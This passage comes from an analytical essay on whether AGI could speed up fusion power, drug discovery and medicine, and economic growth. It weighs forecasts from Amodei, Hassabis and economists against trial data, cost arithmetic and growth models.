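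DeepMind's most ambitious fusion project is its partnership with CFS, announced in October 2025. Before SPARC starts, they are using TORAX, DeepMind's open-source plasma simulator, to run millions of virtual experiments on questions such as how to inject fuel and manage heat, according to Digital Watch's *AI and fusion combine to accelerate clean energy breakthroughs*. Learning programs may later help run SPARC. Commercial Fusion's *DeepMind and CFS announce research partnership* notes that DeepMind is working to improve modelling and operation and is not changing SPARC's core design. Nobody can test how much this helps until SPARC runs.

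AGI could probably improve plasma control much further, because simulators give quick feedback and software is easy to change. But a power station's plasma would get most of its heat from its own fusion reactions, and no tokamak has produced such a plasma. Simulations of it may be inaccurate in ways that only a new machine can reveal. Trial and error on that machine would also be dangerous, because a few disruptions could ruin it.

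### Obstacles outside the plasma

A speaker quoted in ITER's *IAEA World Fusion Energy Group* hardly mentioned plasma control when listing fusion's unsolved problems, which were cost, the flow of power onto materials, tritium breeding and reliability, including how easily workers can inspect and repair a plant. AGI would help more with some of these problems than with others.

**Heat exhaust.** Waste heat and helium leave a tokamak's plasma along a narrow path and can damage the small area of wall they strike. Better control can spread the load, as the snowflake shape does, and AI could search through wall designs faster than people can. But engineers will still need long runs at full power to learn how quickly the wall wears away.

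**Materials.** The neutrons from fusion knock atoms in steel out of place and leave helium bubbles, which makes the metal brittle. Neutrons from existing fission reactors mostly have much lower energy and do not fully reproduce this damage, so engineers are building a dedicated neutron source in Granada, Spain. AI could propose better alloys and choose which samples to test, and a laboratory can irradiate many samples side by side. But the damage builds up with exposure, so testing a part for five years of service takes years unless the test beam delivers neutrons much faster than the reactor would. In the speed-limit formula, this exposure counts as time that thinking cannot shorten.

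**Tritium.** Tritium decays with a half-life of about 12 years and hardly exists in nature. A plant of ARC's size would burn roughly 60 kilograms in a year at full power, more than twice the world's civilian stock, so it would have to make its own. It would do this by surrounding the plasma with lithium, which turns into tritium and helium when neutrons hit it. Each fusion reaction uses one tritium nucleus and releases only one neutron, and some neutrons escape or hit something else, so designers must add materials such as lead or beryllium, which give off extra neutrons when struck. AI could optimise the layout of the breeding system, but nobody has yet run a complete one on a fusion reactor, and showing that one works requires a strong supply of fusion neutrons.

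A fusion power station needs foundations, factories for its magnets and people or robots to assemble it. Neutrons make the inside of the machine radioactive, so robots will have to do the repairs there. AGI that could direct capable robots would help a great deal with both assembly and repairs, but somebody would have to manufacture the robots first.

**Licensing.** Fusion plants are easier to license than fission plants in the United States because the rules treat them more like particle accelerators than fission reactors. Shanahan (2026), in *US company gets approval to build the world’s first fusion power plant*, reports that Helion received two licences for Orion from Washington's state health department in June 2026. AI can prepare applications faster, but paperwork does not seem to be the main cause of delay in this case.

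AGI might also find a design that avoids some of these obstacles. Helion already plans to do this by fusing deuterium with helium-3, a reaction that releases no neutrons. But that fuel needs higher temperatures, and some of the deuterium fuses with itself, which does release neutrons. A superintelligent designer might find a better compromise, or show that a promising design can't work before anyone spends billions on it. This could save decades of work on designs that fail. Engineers would still need at least one round of building and testing, and probably several.

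### The cost of building the plant

Deuterium is plentiful, and the fuel for a working fusion plant would cost very little. The builders would still have to repay the money they borrowed. The capital cost of each megawatt-hour (MWh), roughly what an American home uses in a month, is:

capital cost per MWh = C × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n) ÷ (8.76 × u)

C is the building cost per kilowatt of electrical capacity, r is the interest rate, n is the number of years the owner takes to repay the money, and u is the share of the time that the plant runs. The 8.76 is the number of MWh that one kilowatt of capacity would generate if it ran all year.

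If a fusion plant cost $8,000 per kilowatt, paid off over 30 years at 7 percent interest, the yearly payment would be about $645 per kilowatt. Running 80 percent of the time, each kilowatt of capacity would generate 7.008 MWh a year, so capital alone would cost about $92 per MWh. These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has built such a plant. Free fuel and perfect plasma control would reduce the capital cost per MWh only if they also made the plant cheaper to build or let it run more of the time.

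For comparison, an MIT study that the International Atomic Energy Agency published in adapted form in 2025 assumed that fusion plants would cost between $2,800 and $11,300 per kilowatt to build in 2050, according to The Innovator's *Energy Transition*. In the cheapest case, fusion could supply up to half of the world's electricity by 2100. The table applies the same loan and running time to each figure.

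| Building cost per kW | Capital cost per MWh |
|---|---|
| $2,800 (MIT's lowest scenario) | $32 |
| $4,000 (half the example) | $46 |
| $8,000 (the example) | $92 |
| $11,300 (MIT's highest scenario) | $130 |

Reliability matters nearly as much as the building cost. If the $8,000 plant ran only half the time, its capital cost would rise to $147 per MWh. Slow construction also adds interest. At 7 percent, spending the money evenly over ten years would add roughly 40 percent to the building cost before the plant sold any electricity, compared with less than 20 percent over five years. So AGI could lower the price of fusion power by shortening construction and preventing breakdowns, even if it never improved the physics.

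In many places, solar power with batteries is already cheaper than the example plant. In June 2025 the investment bank Lazard put the full cost of electricity from new American solar farms with storage at $50 to $131 per MWh, before subsidies. That includes running costs, which the fusion figures leave out. But the batteries in Lazard's estimate store only a few hours of output and could not power a northern city through a dark winter week. Fusion could be worth a higher price there, or wherever land is scarce.

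Capital costs would fall to $20 per MWh only if the example plant cost about $1,700 per kilowatt, well below MIT's lowest scenario. AGI with cheap robots might eventually build plants at that price, but the same robots would also make solar farms and batteries cheaper. Households would still pay for the grid, which accounts for roughly two-fifths of the average American electricity price. AGI could help make fusion affordable, but nearly free electricity looks unlikely while power stations and grids remain expensive to build.

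### AI's appetite for electricity

Mumgaard told Axios that people talk about how much energy AI will use, but that AI can also help with supply. In *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, however, Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026) expect AI's energy demand to reach 3 percent of global consumption by 2030, with fossil fuels meeting most of the increase. They call it baseless to believe that AGI is close, and add that even if AGI could solve the climate crisis, there is little reason to think anyone could build it soon enough.

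Their argument about timing holds for fusion even if they are wrong about AGI. They want deep cuts in emissions before the end of this decade, and the builder of the first commercial tokamak does not plan to run it until the early 2030s. A single plant would also meet only a small fraction of the demand from data centres. In 2025 the International Energy Agency projected that data centres of all kinds would use about 945 million MWh in 2030, a little under 3 percent of the world's electricity. Supplying that much would take about 270 plants the size of ARC, running continuously.

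The same demand does make it easier to pay for fusion. AI companies want large amounts of steady power and will sign contracts for plants that do not exist yet. Fusion for Energy (2025), the body that manages the European Union's share of ITER, reports that Google agreed in June 2025 to buy 200 MW from ARC, half its output, and that the Italian energy company Eni followed with a deal worth more than $1 billion. Such contracts normally pay only for delivered electricity, not construction, but they help a company show investors that it will have customers.

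Fusion companies raised $4.48 billion in the year to July 2026, the most in the six years that their trade association has reported the figure, according to World Nuclear News' *Fusion industry raised USD4.5 billion in past year, report says* (2026). More money could pay for several experimental machines at once, which would shorten the wait for results in a way that better software could not. Governments still carry most of the financial risk, since public money makes up about 78 percent of the fusion funding that Fusion for Energy's *Global Fusion Energy Trends* (2026) identified across the United States, China, the EU, Britain and Japan.

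## Could AGI cure most diseases, and how soon?

Amodei has made the most specific forecasts of what AI could do for health. He expects them to come true within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI arriving, though he admits he did not use "any rigorous methodology". They depend on AI acting as a "virtual biologist" that runs new experiments, because analysing existing data cannot fill the gaps in it.

| Condition | Amodei's forecast | Rough time before a trial can show that a treatment works |
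|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | Reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infections | Days to months, if the infection is common |
| Cancer | Cases and deaths down by 95% or more | Months for tumour shrinkage, often years for survival |
| Genetic disease | Prevention of most cases, cures for most existing patients | Often months, if a blood test can show the effect |
| Mental illness | Cures or very effective treatment for most conditions | Weeks for symptoms, longer for relapse |
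| Alzheimer's disease | Prevention | Years |
| Ageing | Human lifespan doubled to about 150 | Decades |

His cancer forecast goes further than the trend he bases it on. He notes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2 percent a year for decades. Another 50 to 100 years at that pace would cut them by 64 to 87 percent, which is a huge gain but less than the 95 percent he forecasts. Part of the past decline came from people quitting smoking, which cleverer researchers can't speed up.

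### From target to patient

A new drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to go from the choice of a target to approval, and testing in people takes a median of 8.3 years, according to *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier*. Only about 7.9 percent of drugs that enter human trials are approved.

In discovery, the first stage, researchers choose a target, usually a protein that seems to drive the disease, and look for a molecule that changes what it does. AI already helps most at this stage. Chemists can use AlphaFold's predictions to see where a molecule might attach to a protein, and newer programs design molecules to fit. Insilico Medicine, a Hong Kong-listed company, says in Springer Nature Communities' *AI Meets IPF* that it has cut the average time from starting a project to naming a candidate drug to 13 months, compared with 2.5 to 4 years across the industry. Choosing the right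 target is harder, because a protein can be easy to block and still have little to do with why patients are ill.

Next, researchers test the candidate on cells and animals to see whether it is toxic and whether it works. AI can predict some kinds of toxicity, so chemists can discard bad molecules earlier. It can't yet replace animal tests, which are themselves unreliable. Many drugs have cleared Alzheimer's-like damage from the brains of mice and then failed in people.

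Human trials have three phases. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* gives the figures published by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Phase 1 tests safety and dose in 20 to 100 people, and about 70 percent of drugs pass. Phase 2 tests up to several hundred patients for signs that the drug works, and about 33 percent pass. Phase 3 compares the drug with the alternative in 300 to 3,000 patients, and 25 to 30 percent pass. Multiplying the three rates gives an overall success rate of 6 to 7 percent, close to the 7.9 percent above.

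AI can help match patients to trials and monitor the results, but it can't reliably predict whether a drug will help a patient. The Nobel-winning chemist Michael Levitt told an audience in Shanghai this year that there are good computer models of atoms and proteins, "but we don't have good computer models for patients", according to City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part*.

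After the trials, the company applies for approval, and AI can help write and check the paperwork. Most pills are easy to manufacture. Cancer treatments made from a patient's own immune cells are much harder, because technicians have to make each dose separately. Robots directed by AGI could make these treatments less expensive to produce.

Finally, the drug has to reach patients. Amodei argues that medicine does better at this than most technologies, because people generally use new drugs once they exist. That is truer in rich countries. McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress* describes lenacapavir, an HIV drug taken once every six months that gave complete protection in a trial of 5,300 women in South Africa and Uganda. Its American list price at launch was more than $28,000 a year. Generic manufacturers have agreed to sell it in 120 poorer countries for about $40 a year from 2027, so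 the price a patient faces depends largely on licensing deals.

### Results in patients

The best-documented AI drug is Insilico's rentosertib, for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Patients live for an average of 3 to 4 years after diagnosis, according to *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, from Peking Union Medical College Hospital, which led a trial of the drug. Insilico used one AI program to find a target, an enzyme called TNIK, and another to design a molecule that blocks it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that the company went from target to drug candidate in about 18 months, then tested the drug's safety in 78 healthy volunteers.

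Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, reported the first trial in patients. They randomly assigned 71 people to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks, alongside their usual medicines. Forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath, rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres on placebo, according to *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*.

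Any rise is striking in a disease that normally only gets worse. But the 71 patients were divided among four groups of about 18, so a few unusual patients could shift a group's average substantially. Adverse effects included liver toxicity and diarrhoea (*A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*). By comparison, a phase 3 trial of nerandomilast, another drug for the disease, enrolled 1,177 patients. Among its US patients, lung capacity fell over a year by 258 millilitres on placebo and 126 millilitres on the higher dose (*Effect of Nerandomilast in US Patients with Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*). Nerandomilast slowed the decline without stopping it, which is a reason to be cautious about a small, short trial that found an improvement.

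Rentosertib's phase 3 trial began in September 2026. City News Service reports that it will treat 320 patients at 47 Chinese sites for 52 weeks and should finish at the end of 2029. That would be almost nine years after Insilico named the molecule as its candidate in early 2021. Testing has gone at roughly the normal speed, even though AI made the discovery unusually fast.

The AI-designed drug closest to American approval is zasocitinib, a daily pill for the skin disease psoriasis. In two phase 3 trials, Takeda found that about 70 percent of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with about 31 percent on apremilast, an older pill, and 12 percent on placebo. Serious adverse events were also more common, at 3 percent compared with less than 1 percent on placebo. In June 2026, zasocitinib also beat a newer pill, Sotyktu, completely clearing the skin of more than 2.5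 times as many patients, according to BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial*. The FDA is due to decide on it in the first quarter of 2027.

How much credit AI deserves for zasocitinib is debatable. AIAIAI.FYI reports that Nimbus, the company that discovered the drug, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation. Sotyktu blocks the same protein, TYK2, so Takeda already had good evidence that blocking it helps patients. Computers helped chemists find a better molecule for a target people had already chosen well.

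China approved its first AI-assisted original drug, the Covid-19 pill Mprosevir, in 2026. The approval is conditional and covers mild to moderate infections in adults, according to Canal 26's *La IA acelera la medicina* (2026). The developers first used DNA tags to search a library of 49 billion compounds and found more than 100 promising ones. AI narrowed these to nine within days, and chemists then spent two years improving the best. The project took three and a half years from discovery to the end of the trials. AI saved some of that time, but it also helped that Pfizer's Paxlovid had already shown that blocking the viral enzyme 3CL protease works. Mprosevir attacks the same enzyme, as 聯合新聞網's *3年半完成臨床試驗！陸首款AI輔助研發藥獲批上市 揭生醫產業新篇章* explains. Covid patients also recover or get worse within weeks, so the researchers could get results quickly.

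Isomorphic Labs, the drug company that grew out of DeepMind's work on AlphaFold, has moved more slowly than its founder, Hassabis, hoped. In January 2025 he wanted a drug in human trials by the end of that year, and a year later he was aiming for the end of 2026. Large drug companies remain interested. According to Dubach in *AI can now design drugs in seconds*, Novartis doubled its joint projects with Isomorphic to six in 2025, and Johnson & Johnson signed a deal in January 2026. Those companies have presumably seen promising laboratory results, but only trials can show whether the drugs help patients.

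### Success rates so far

In 2024 Madura Jayatunga and colleagues published the first systematic count of how AI-discovered drugs do in trials. Of 24 molecules that had completed phase 1, 21 succeeded, or 88 percent, compared with a historical rate of 40 to 65 percent (*Redefining drug discovery*). In phase 2 the success rate was about 40 percent, similar to that of other drugs. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers a convincing explanation: phase 1 mostly tests the molecule, and AI is good at designing molecules that the body tolerates, while phase 2 tests whether the researchers were right about the disease.

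Even the advantage in phase 1 is uncertain. With only 24 molecules, the 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 69 to 96 percent, which just includes the FDA's figure of 70 percent for drugs in general. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* also reports an objection from Andreas Bender and colleagues that most AI projects have worked on well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. A company that made the same cautious choices without AI might have done just as well.

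The phase 2 comparison depends on which historical average one uses. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* (November 2026) reports that 45 percent of drugs from AI-focused companies advanced beyond phase 2, against 29 percent across the industry. The 40 percent from 2024 would also have been an improvement on that lower average. The data are still limited. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) cites a count presented to American cancer specialists that year, which found that 117 AI-enabled drugs had entered trials, 60 had completed phase 1 and only 8 had completed a later stage. Insilico's co-chief executive, Ren Feng, has an interest in claiming a higher success rate, but he told City News Service that AI drugs have not shown one yet.

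Several AI-discovered drugs have failed. Recursion's REC-994 had little effect on patients, and BenevolentAI cut 30 percent of its staff after its main drug did not work (*AI in Drug Discovery*). A treatment for the nerve disease ALS that Verge Genomics identified using AI did not get past an early trial (Bilodeau 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*). These failures are no worse than the industry's usual record, but they suggest that AI has not yet solved how to choose which biological targets drugs should act on.

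### Faster discovery or fewer failures

AI could bring more cures by finding drugs faster or by making fewer of them fail. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* gives 3 to 5 years as the industry's usual time for discovery. Suppose discovery takes four years and human testing takes the median 8.3 years.

| Scenario | Total years | Speed-up | Approvals per 100 drugs entering trials |
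|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 12.3 | 1x | 7.9 |
| Discovery takes 18 months | 9.8 | 1.3x | 7.9 |
| Discovery is instant | 8.3 | 1.5x | 7.9 |
| Trial success rate doubles | 12.3 | 1x | 15.8 |

Instant discovery would bring each drug to patients four years sooner, which would matter to anyone who would otherwise die in those years. But it would not increase the number of drugs approved each year unless companies also ran more trials, which need patients, hospitals and money. The average cancer drug spends 10.8 years in trials, at a cost of $671 million including failures. Doubling the success rate would matter more than instant discovery because it would double the number of new drugs each year from the same number of trials.

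The gain is especially large for diseases that have no good treatment. If n drugs enter trials for a disease and each has a probability p of success, then:

P(at least one works) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With ten drugs, doubling each drug's chance of success from 7.9 to 15.8 percent raises the chance of at least one success from 56 to 82 percent. This calculation assumes that the drugs succeed or fail independently, which is often false. For years, many Alzheimer's drugs targeted the same protein, amyloid, and tended to fail together. An AI system that suggested ten different targets could therefore raise the chance of at least one success even if each drug were no more likely to work.

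Most of the room for improvement is in phases 2 and 3, but AI's clearest success so far has been in phase 1. If every drug passed phase 1, approvals would rise by only about 40 percent, because 70 percent of drugs already pass. Raising the phase 2 pass rate from 33 to 66 percent would double approvals.

There is good evidence that better targets would help. In *Nature* in 2024, Eric Minikel and colleagues reported that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to succeed if human genetic evidence linked their target to the disease. Researchers found many of those links by comparing the genes and medical records of hundreds of thousands of people. AGI could search such records far more thoroughly and recommend what to measure next.

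### Shorter trials

Amodei's forecasts also need trials to be much faster. At 8.3 years each, a period of 5 to 10 years has room for one round of trials at most, and scientists would have no time to learn from the first round and try again. He assumes that a drug could get through in about a year. He blames much of the present delay on drugs that barely work, since researchers need huge trials to detect a small benefit. A standard approximation shows why:

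patients per group ≈ 16 × (σ/δ)²

Here δ is the average difference the drug makes and σ is how much patients vary. If the drug's effect is a fifth of the normal variation, the trial needs about 400 patients in each group. If the effect is four times as large, 25 in each group are enough. Amodei's best example is the Covid-19 vaccines, which worked so well that regulators authorised them within about nine months. He thinks two months would have been possible.

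However, small trials can miss dangerous side effects. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that occurs in one person in a thousand, researchers have to treat about 3,000 people. Even a powerful drug can also take a long time to test if the disease progresses slowly. The Covid-19 trials ended quickly partly because the virus was infecting so many people. In a trial to prevent Alzheimer's, volunteers start out healthy, and researchers may have to wait years for enough of those on placebo to fall ill.

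Researchers can sometimes avoid the wait with a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that predicts the outcome patients care about. The amount of HIV in the blood is a good surrogate that let doctors judge new HIV drugs within months. Other surrogates have misled doctors. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, assuming this would save lives. A trial then found that patients on two of the drugs died at more than twice the rate of those on placebo. AGI could probably find better surrogates, but someone would still have to check them against what eventually happened to patients.

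McCarty thinks the trouble starts much earlier, because biologists know too little about cells to predict what a change will do. When scientists deleted an important gene, Akt1, from mice, about 40 percent died as newborns and the rest seemed normal. Experiments are also slow. Inserting DNA into cells, a routine step, can take up to a week, and one laboratory spent six months finding out that a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket was ruining its experiment. McCarty concludes that biologists need faster experiments and better measurements before AI can reach its potential. He expects AI to help with both, so he disagrees with Amodei mainly about the order and speed of events.

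Levitt is more hopeful about the last stage, and said he would not be surprised if phase 3 results became predictable within five years. If he is right, companies could drop most failures before spending hundreds of millions on them. But regulators would be reckless to skip phase 3 based on a prediction until the same method had been right many times. So in the first few years of successful prediction, companies would run fewer wasted trials, but patients would wait almost as long for the drugs that work.

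Governments could also make trials faster without AI. In 2020 a British trial called RECOVERY enrolled thousands of Covid-19 patients through ordinary hospitals, with very little paperwork for the staff. Within about three months it showed that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by a third.

Within ten years of AGI, new vaccines, antiviral drugs and treatments for many single-gene diseases seem plausible, because researchers can often identify the cause and see results quickly. Many cancers could also become much more treatable. Preventing most Alzheimer's disease in that time, and proving it, would require a surrogate measure that doctors could trust to predict the disease. Curing most diseases within a decade is possible if AGI transforms both the choice of drug targets and clinical trials, but the drugs tested so far give little evidence of either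 change.

### AI in the clinic

AI can also help doctors make better use of existing medicine. In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, published a study of an assistant that checks a clinician's notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. The study compared visits to clinicians who had the assistant with visits to those who didn't, 39,849 in all. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors in the group with AI. Patients in that group were not significantly more likely to report feeling better. OpenAI was testing its own product, so an independent trial would carry more weight.

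The strongest evidence comes from breast screening. Researchers in Sweden randomly assigned more than 100,000 women either to the usual system, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to one in which AI decided which scans needed a second reader and marked suspicious areas. Screening with AI detected 29 percent more cancers and required 44 percent fewer readings by radiologists. Finding more cancers is not always good, since some would never have caused harm, so the researchers also counted the cancers that appeared between screenings. In January 2026 they reported 1.55 of these per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. The difference could be due to chance, but the result makes it unlikely that AI was missing many dangerous tumours.

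Giving the public a chatbot may do less good. Researchers at Oxford asked about 1,300 people to work out what was wrong in written medical scenarios and what to do about it. The AI models named a relevant condition in about 95 percent of cases when they were given the full scenario. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35 percent of cases, and did no better than a control group using whatever sources they liked. The chatbot users often left out important details or failed to pick the right answer from the model's suggestions. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking the right questions.

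Doctors can also come to depend on AI. At four Polish clinics, doctors who had got used to AI assistance in colonoscopies found precancerous growths in 22 percent of the examinations they did without it, down from 28 percent before the clinics introduced it. The study was not randomised, so something else may have caused the drop. Dependence would matter less if the AI were always available and always at least as good as the doctor it replaced.

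These gains are modest compared with a cure for cancer, but they can arrive much sooner because clinics can install new software within weeks. In places with few doctors, a reliable AI system might save more lives in its first few years than any new drug.

### Ageing

Amodei's forecast of a 150-year lifespan is the most speculative of all. He points out that life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to 75, so a second doubling would continue the trend. He also notes that some drugs extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 percent, and that some turtles live for 200 years. He accepts that slowing ageing is biologically different from curing disease, but trusts that science would find a way to continue the trend.

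The trend is a weak argument because most of the increase came from saving children and young adults. An American aged 65 could expect to live about 12 more years in 1900 and about 18 more in 2000. The oldest person on record, Jeanne Calment, died in 1997 at 122, and nobody has lived longer since, despite nearly three decades of medical progress.

The arithmetic of death rates also makes it hard to reach 150 by curing diseases one at a time. Among adults, the yearly risk of dying doubles roughly every eight years of age:

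risk at age x ≈ risk at age 30 × 2^((x − 30)/8)

Halving the risk of death at every age therefore adds roughly eight years to life expectancy. Adding 75 years would take more than nine halvings, which would cut the risk at each age over 600-fold. Eliminating cancer would add only about three years, because most of the people spared would soon die of something else. Reaching 150 would require a treatment that slows the doubling of risk with age, and nobody has shown that any drug does this in people.

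AGI might find a drug that greatly extends human lifespan. The rat results suggest lifespan is not completely fixed, and researchers have put far less effort into ageing than into cancer. But confirming that such a drug worked would take decades. If people aged 60 began taking it in 2035, they could not reach 150 until 2125. Amodei says AI might double the human lifespan within his 5-to-10-year timeframe without anyone knowing it yet. He thinks the most important need may be a reliable biological marker of ageing, one that a drug could improve only by slowing ageing itself. Scientists already estimate biological age from chemical marks on DNA, but they don't know whether a drug that lowers the estimate would make a person live longer.

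## Would AGI end scarcity?

Demis Hassabis thinks AGI could bring "radical abundance", in which people no longer feel that one person's gain must be another's loss (reported in O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026, *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*). Economists call a good scarce if, at a price of zero, people would want more of it than there is. Nurses' time and seats at a World Cup final are scarce, but air in most places is not. Rich people face scarcity too, since a billionaire who spends an afternoon on one thing can't spend it on another.

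Poverty means having too little to live decently, so a society could end it while many goods remained scarce. The World Bank estimates that about 800 million people live on less than $3 a day, although the world's output, shared equally, would come to more than $50 a day per person. Output is already large enough to end extreme poverty, so whether AGI would end it depends largely on who receives the extra output.

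### The case for explosive growth

The world economy has grown by about 3 percent a year since 1900, doubling every 20 to 30 years. In *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, Davidson (2021) asked whether AI could make it grow ten times as fast. At 30 percent a year, his threshold for "explosive" growth, the economy would double in under three years and be almost 14 times as large after ten.

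For thousands of years, bigger harvests fed more people, more people had more ideas, and better ideas led to bigger harvests, so growth gradually sped up. That stopped around 1900, when people in the richest countries were having fewer children as their incomes rose, so extra output no longer produced extra workers. The argument is that AGI with capable robots could restart the process, because companies could spend their profits on more AI workers, which would produce more profits and more ideas.

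Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, use a simple model of an economy in which machines can do all the work:

output = A × K^a

K is the stock of machines, including AI workers, and A is the level of technology. Doubling K multiplies output by 2^a, so if a is 1, twice as many machines produce twice as much. Research raises A with diminishing returns, and doubling research effort eventually multiplies A by 2^r. Growth keeps accelerating if a + r is greater than 1. One estimate of r for the American economy is 0.32, in which case a must exceed 0.68. If a is 1, doubling both machines and research then raises output about 2.5-fold, and people can reinvest the larger output so that the next doubling comes sooner.

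Growth could be explosive for a while even if technology stood still. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated that the economy would grow by more than 30 percent a year if the computing hardware for one AI worker cost no more than:

$150,000 × s^(10/7)

Here s is the share of output that people reinvest. The estimated cost of an AI worker is about $15,000, based on 2023 chip prices and an estimate of how much computing the human brain does. At that price s has to be about 20 percent, which is an ordinary rate of saving. But estimates of the brain's computing differ enormously. If an AI worker needed ten times as much, people would have to reinvest everything they produced. The $15,000 also leaves out robot bodies, although cheaper chips and better software would lower the cost.

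Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek reviewed economists' models of advanced AI and found a wide range of results, from a moderate acceleration to output that becomes infinite within a finite time. Infinite output is impossible, so a model that predicts it must leave out some limit. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that output could grow roughly 100-fold before land or energy stopped it, even without more efficient use of either. They note that sunlight delivers about 1,000 times as much energy as people use, and that towns and cities cover only about 1.5 percent of habitable land. At 30 percent a year, 100-fold growth would take less than 18 years, so explosive growth could make people vastly richer but might not last long.

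Erdil and Besiroglu estimate about a 50 percent chance of explosive growth by 2100. They report that Davidson estimated 30 percent, assuming someone develops sufficiently advanced AI.

### Weak links

Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, accepts that AI could speed up growth but expects the acceleration to be slow. He points out in *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026) that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times as productive.

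Part of the explanation is Baumol's cost disease, which the economist William Baumol described in the 1960s. Performing a string quartet takes as many players and minutes as it did in Beethoven's day, while a factory worker produces far more. Musicians' pay has to rise anyway, or they would leave for better-paid jobs, so concerts become more expensive compared with factory goods. The same is true of nursing and teaching. As factory goods get cheaper, people spend a growing share of their income on services that have hardly improved, and further progress in factories adds less and less to overall growth. In slides for the Public Affairs Council (2025), Jones wrote that growth depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

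How much this slows growth depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one thing can make up for less of another. It is the percentage by which producers increase their use of one task, relative to another, when its relative price falls by 1 percent. At an elasticity of zero, producers need tasks in fixed proportions, as a bicycle needs two wheels and one frame. Below 1, every task is essential, and the scarcest ones, which Jones calls "weak links", limit total output.

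Suppose half of all tasks become 1,000 times more productive and the other half don't change. Compared with before, output would be:

at elasticity 1: 1,000^½ × 1^½ ≈ 32

at elasticity 0.5: 1 / (½ × 1/1,000 + ½ × 1/1) ≈ 2

At 0.5, even infinite productivity in the first half would only double output. This assumes everyone stays in the same job. If people and equipment no longer needed for the fast tasks moved to the slow ones, output would rise further.

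| Elasticity | Output if people and equipment stay put | Output if they move to the slow tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32x | 32x |
| 0.75 | 6.0x | 8.3x |
| 0.5 | 2.0x | 3.8x |
| 0.3 | 1.3x | 2.7x |

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) use an elasticity of 0.3 and suppose that AI does all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of the economy, with infinite productivity. Output rises by only 18 percent, but the calculation leaves the displaced workers idle. If those workers all moved into the remaining human jobs and did them equally well, the same approach would give a gain of about 48 percent.

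Erdil and Besiroglu get a far larger number by assuming that AI can do more and that people and equipment can move to the tasks it can't do. With 90 percent of tasks automated and an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, output rises 100-fold, compared with tenfold if nothing moved. In practice, moving would take time, and many workers would be bad at the remaining jobs, such as accountants who had to become electricians.

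Jones and Tonetti ran a full simulation, in which workers do move and automation speeds up research. When machines improved at the pace typical of American business since 1950, growth still accelerated slowly, reaching 2.5 percent a year by 2075. People in 2060 were only 13 percent richer than if growth had stayed constant. In a second simulation, machines throughout the economy improved as fast as those in the computer industry. Growth then reached 9.6 percent a year by 2040, and incomes became infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always needed people. If 3 percent of tasks did, growth would eventually fall to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5 percent a year.

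The historical data behind these simulations are shaky. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks industries had automated and when, a step they call "heroic". Halving ChatGPT's estimates would cut the minimum gap between machines' and workers' yearly improvement from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1. The elasticity is also uncertain. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87, but those measure substitution between labour and capital, which partly reflects automation. Jones and Tonetti's 0.3 measures substitution between tasks, so it does not directly conflict with those estimates.

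A bigger problem is that both simulations extrapolate from past automation, when machines took over tasks gradually, whereas AGI could take over most intellectual tasks within a few years. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a post on the blog Bayesian Investor, makes a similar objection and forecasts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, though that forecast is one person's judgement.

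The weak-links argument is a good reason to doubt that AI confined to computers would cause explosive growth, because so much physical work would remain. The argument is weaker if AGI also controls cheap, capable robots, since few tasks would then be left to hold the economy back. Governments could preserve some weak links by law, for instance by requiring a human judge or doctor. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt such rules would last if breaking them were profitable enough. From the 1780s England tried to stop skilled workers and machinery from leaving the country, but smugglers got them out, and by the 1840s the government had given up.

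### Forecasts and measured growth

In 2024 the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) over the next decade. He assumed that AI could profitably take over only a small share of tasks, so his figure is a poor guide to AGI. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, later estimated that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker in the countries most exposed to it.

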